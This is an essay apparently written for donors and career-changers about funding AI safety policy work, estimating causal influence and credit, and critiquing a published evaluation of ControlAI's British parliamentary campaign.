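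*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post by someone who works in AI safety communications and policy, urges small donors to act fast and start projects that the biggest funders won't. Its author could benefit from such gifts, but the advice is sensible as long as donors find out why the big funders said no. A project may be too small or too political for them, or they may have examined it and found it weak. Donors can ask the group running the project which funders it approached and what those funders said.

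Many funds are closed to small donors. Coefficient Giving is looking for people who give over $250,000 a year, and the private funds at Longview Philanthropy require over $100,000. Manifund lets anyone give to projects with public proposals. The Transformative AI Fund also takes donations, but as of 1 November it hadn't published any of its grants, so donors had to trust its staff.

### The large funder

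A large funder has to consider what other funders will do. Suppose it gives $1 million to a group that would have raised $800,000 from other funders. The group gains only $200,000, and the other funders have $800,000 left to give elsewhere. The grant may still be good if they spend that money well, just as Dana's Senate job looked better once the other candidate had useful work to do.

A large funder may therefore make the best use of its money by supporting work that others can't pay for. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, would get little from Anthropic's staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, but Epoch AI accepts company money. A funder with no stake in AI companies can support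 evaluators and critics without raising doubts about their independence. Coefficient Giving and its main donors try to protect their own independence by giving away, by default, any shares they receive from investing in AI companies.

Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside funders grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as its main donors' marginal AI safety grants, partly because those donors are badly placed to support some projects. It is trying to attract these funders, so they should ask to see the calculation and ask whether the range describes the average grant or only the best ones.

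Small grants can be useful for large funders too. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totalling about $1.2 million. One provided $200,000 to fund a team for six months to test whether AI models manipulate people, because the EU's AI Office needed the measurements before its enforcement powers began in August. This grant is much easier to review than general support for "AI governance" because it had a specific user, purpose and deadline.

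### The mid-career professional

Someone with 15 years' experience has more to offer than a graduate but gives up more by changing jobs. *Techies Wanted*, a guide to policy work for people with technical backgrounds, argues that many of them wrongly rule themselves out because they aren't "politics people". Hardware engineers can design ways to monitor chips, security specialists can protect models from theft, programmers can build tests, and others can advise officials. The guide describes an influential policymaker who came to favour restrictions on releasing some models openly after learning that retraining a finished model takes only a small fraction of the computing power used to train it. The anecdote gives no names, but it shows how a basic technical fact could matter more than political skill.

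People without technical training may be at least as hard to replace as those with it, because managers are scarce. 80,000 Hours warns that field building looks less impressive on a CV than direct work, and that moving from direct work into field building is easier than the reverse. Someone unsure which to choose could therefore take the direct job first, unless the field-building post would otherwise stay empty.

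A reader of Bergal's piece complained that people with a decade's experience in public health or homelessness feel pressure to switch to AI regardless of their skills. Another reader replied that two doctors with public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk, but two successes don't show that most such moves are wise. A public health official who is good at running emergency exercises could run one for an AI incident before resigning, and see whether there is demand for more.

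People who can't afford a longer trial may be able to get a grant. BlueDot offers career transition grants, which generally start at $20,000 and go up to $200,000, and it takes 12 days on average to decide. Before accepting a grant, the applicant should write down what would count as a failed trial and how they would return to their old career.

### Writing the expected chain in advance

The same discipline helps with a project whose effects will be hard to see. Suppose a researcher writes a memo for Senator Cantwell's staff on how other safety regulators enforce their rules. The expected chain might be:

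1. By the end of January, an aide working on the bill reads the memo.
2. By the end of February, the aide asks a question or requests draft wording.
3. The published bill gives a named body power to enforce the standards.
4. The committee approves the bill with that power intact.

If each step has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the chance that all four happen is 1 in 16. A bill that dies in committee is therefore weak evidence that the memo was bad. The outcomes of the first two steps are better evidence of the memo's quality, and they are known within weeks.

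The researcher should also write a stopping rule, such as "If nobody has asked a question by 28 February, offer the memo to two other offices, then stop." Without one, it is easy to find reasons to continue. If the project is also meant to train the author, as Dafoe's view of field building would suggest, the plan should name the skill and say how somebody will test it.

### Finding out what caused a decision

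The reviewer should ask the decision-maker or an aide "What shaped this clause?", which they can answer without mentioning the memo, rather than "Did our memo help?", which tends to get a polite yes. It is better still to ask about the office's plans before sending the memo, because people adjust their memories of earlier plans. An aide who opposed the clause is also worth asking.

The next step is to list rival explanations and look for evidence that would be surprising if they were true. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the memo influenced the bill. An unusual penalty formula from the memo then appears in the text. If the reviewer would expect that 60% of the time with influence and 5% without it, the odds become:

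(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.90 × 0.05) = 1.33

That is a 57% chance of influence. If the shared wording is a common phrase that would appear 40% of the time anyway, the chance rises only to 14%. The percentages are guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to treat every resemblance as proof.

A project can't be credited with results that came before it. Founders Pledge gave the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard built on the coalition's standard format for AI test results, which the US testing centre CAISI has adopted. The adoption is a good reason to think the coalition can produce things governments use, but it isn't a result of the dashboard.

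Funders can also check what happened to the applicants they narrowly rejected. If most of those projects went ahead anyway and did about as well as the funded ones, the grants achieved less than the grantees' reports suggest.

Credit is hard to assign when several groups contribute to the same success. Three groups sponsored California's SB 53. Suppose the law was worth 12 units and would have failed if any one of them had stayed out. Each can then truthfully claim a difference of 12, and a funder who adds up the claims gets 36. If any two would have been enough, each made a difference of zero, although together they were essential. The simplest solution is to compare the value of the law with the cost of the whole coalition. A funder who needs a figure for each group can give each a share of the value, as long as the shares add up to no more than 12.

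The same problem affects careers. Respondents to the 2023 survey could name four influences, so one researcher might appear as a success in four annual reports.

### Four measures of influence

| Measure | What it shows | How a group can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in policy documents | Somebody involved knew about the work | Publish many papers on subjects officials already cite, or count documents by its own former staff |
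| Meetings | An office was willing to listen | Count repeat visits, junior aides and offices that already agree |
| Adopted text | Somebody used the wording | Suggest clauses that the sponsor already planned, or that are too weak for anyone to oppose |
| Changed decisions | Somebody acted differently because of the work | Ask only grateful officials, or exaggerate how firm their earlier plans were |

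Changed decisions matter most, but they are rare and the evidence for them is often confidential, as in the dispute over forecasting's results. Adopted text is a good second choice because outsiders can compare drafts. Counting meetings helps manage a campaign from week to week but is a poor basis for renewing a grant, because a group paid by the meeting would soon arrange more of them.

### A published evaluation

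Few evaluations of AI policy groups exist, and funders have found such groups difficult to evaluate. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, once said it saw no clear or easy way to tell whether policy giving could compete with its top charities. The European AI & Society Fund (2023) published a review of its grantees' work, including their advocacy on the EU AI Act, but based it on the grantees' own reports. Many grantees also worked in coalitions, so their successes overlap.

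The most detailed public example is lgonza's evaluation of ControlAI's British campaign. ControlAI had ties to lgonza, supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. lgonza chose eight other British campaigns that differed in size, subject and tactics, then compared how many supporters each had recruited, how long it took and how many staff it used. lgonza also rated how much each campaign asked of politicians and how new the issue was.

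ControlAI's speed looks less striking after dividing the figures by the staff who worked on Parliament:

| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Signatures per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | About 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 |
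| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 |

By this measure ControlAI is about level with Zero Hour. But Zero Hour had over 75,000 registered supporters to help, and it began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. ControlAI had neither advantage, so its result is still impressive. The Big Ask had the fewest signatures per person but won a law, which is a good reason not to rank campaigns by signatures alone.

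lgonza also concludes that ControlAI is likely to be among the most cost-effective choices for donors worried about extinction. That doesn't follow from how quickly it recruits, because the evaluation has no estimate of how much a signature reduces the risk. Signatures can also lose their value at an election. The Conservative Environment Network had over 130 MPs at its peak, but only 49 were left after the 2024 election. An independent reviewer could follow ControlAI's 125 signatories through their next votes on AI, and compare them with similar members who never had a briefing.
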